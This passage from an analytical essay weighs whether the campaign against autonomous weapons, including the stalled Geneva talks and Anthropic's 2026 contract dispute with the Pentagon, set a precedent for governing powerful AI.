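Some of the same people worked on both issues. Max Tegmark, who co-founded FLI, has campaigned on existential risk from AI for more than a decade. In November 2026 he criticised the Geneva agreement, saying governments were content to talk about the weapons "for the 14th year". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists briefs from retired military officers, civil liberties groups and a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists. Pope Leo XIV had joined the humanitarian groups calling for rules on autonomous weapons.

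These connections are real, but it is hard to say which issue led people to the other. FLI was founded to reduce large-scale risks and took up weapons in its second year, so Tegmark did not learn about the dangers of advanced AI from the campaign. The briefs in the Anthropic case came from groups with many different interests. A former general, a civil liberties lawyer and a technology lobbyist could all object to how the government had treated the company without sharing any view about weapons.

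Amodei also defines fully autonomous weapons in language similar to that of campaigners in 2013, as weapons that take people out of the loop altogether and automate "selecting and engaging targets". The Pentagon's 2012 directive likewise defined them by whether they select and engage targets without a human. The campaign probably helped to make these terms familiar, but Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon and had good reason to use its language.

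The limits companies set for themselves are the most promising evidence for a precedent. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google promised not to build weapons. In 2026 Anthropic gave up a large customer rather than drop an exception for autonomous weapons, citing AI safety. A company that has refused a government over weapons may find it easier to refuse other demands, such as releasing a model before testing is finished.

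However, Anthropic's reasons suggest that it was already worried about powerful AI and applied this worry to weapons, rather than the reverse. It told the court that dropping the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which was the safe development of advanced AI. Neither Amodei's statement nor the company's arguments in the order credit the campaign. The company defended the surveillance exception just as firmly, although Stop Killer Robots had never campaigned for it.

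These limits were also too weak to copy. Lin's order describes the restrictions as "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, a weakness that Google's employees also identified in their company's 2026 agreement. Another company had taken a deal within hours of Trump's order. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract records that Biddle obtained by suing the government. The records show close ties between the military and all the leading American developers, including Anthropic.

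### What counts against it

Thirteen years after the CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, they have no treaty. Aguirre chose the subject because he thought agreement would be comparatively easy. If governments cannot agree on a fairly narrow class of weapons that most of them want to restrict, they seem unlikely to agree on general-purpose AI, which has many more uses and is worth far more to their economies.

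The talks on autonomous weapons may have set a bad precedent. Governments that oppose limits have learned that they can take part for years, accept principles nobody disputes and weaken each mandate by changing a verb. Diplomats who have watched this may be more reluctant to start talks on powerful AI, which is a harder subject, or may at least refuse to hold them in a forum that works by consensus.

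Rules on general AI have meanwhile developed separately from the weapons talks. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive binding law on the subject, excludes defence entirely, as Constantin points out. European legislators could regulate commercial AI without first agreeing about armies. This weakens the argument that the weapons campaign set a precedent, because the Act leaves out the campaign's subject. But Aguirre complained that the OECD's principles, by leaving out armies, also left out military rivalry, and the same complaint could be made about the Act.

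### Why neither case settles the question

The Geneva record is weak evidence about AI in particular, because a forum in which any of 128 states can block a decision would have struggled to restrict any weapon that Russia and the United States wanted to keep. The same forum banned blinding lasers within a few years because armies had little use for them. Learning whether work on weapons prepares governments for work on powerful AI would require comparing the present with a world without the campaign. Governments in that world might be further behind on AI, or they might have turned to general models sooner.

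Aguirre's argument was also about what would follow a successful agreement. None has been reached so far, but that does not show that a treaty would be useless as a model. For example, inspectors of advanced AI would face some of the same technical problems as inspectors of drones. If the drafting in 2027 and 2028 produces a workable way to check whether a drone's software has changed, they could borrow from it even if the agreement bound no country.

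The Anthropic dispute involves one company and one unusually hostile administration. A final court victory for Anthropic would establish that the government may not punish a company for criticising it, which would protect developers who want to set limits. But developers would not have to set any, and the Pentagon could still buy from those that don't. A defeat would make it riskier for any company to refuse a government demand, whether the demand concerned a weapon or the release of a system its makers considered misaligned.
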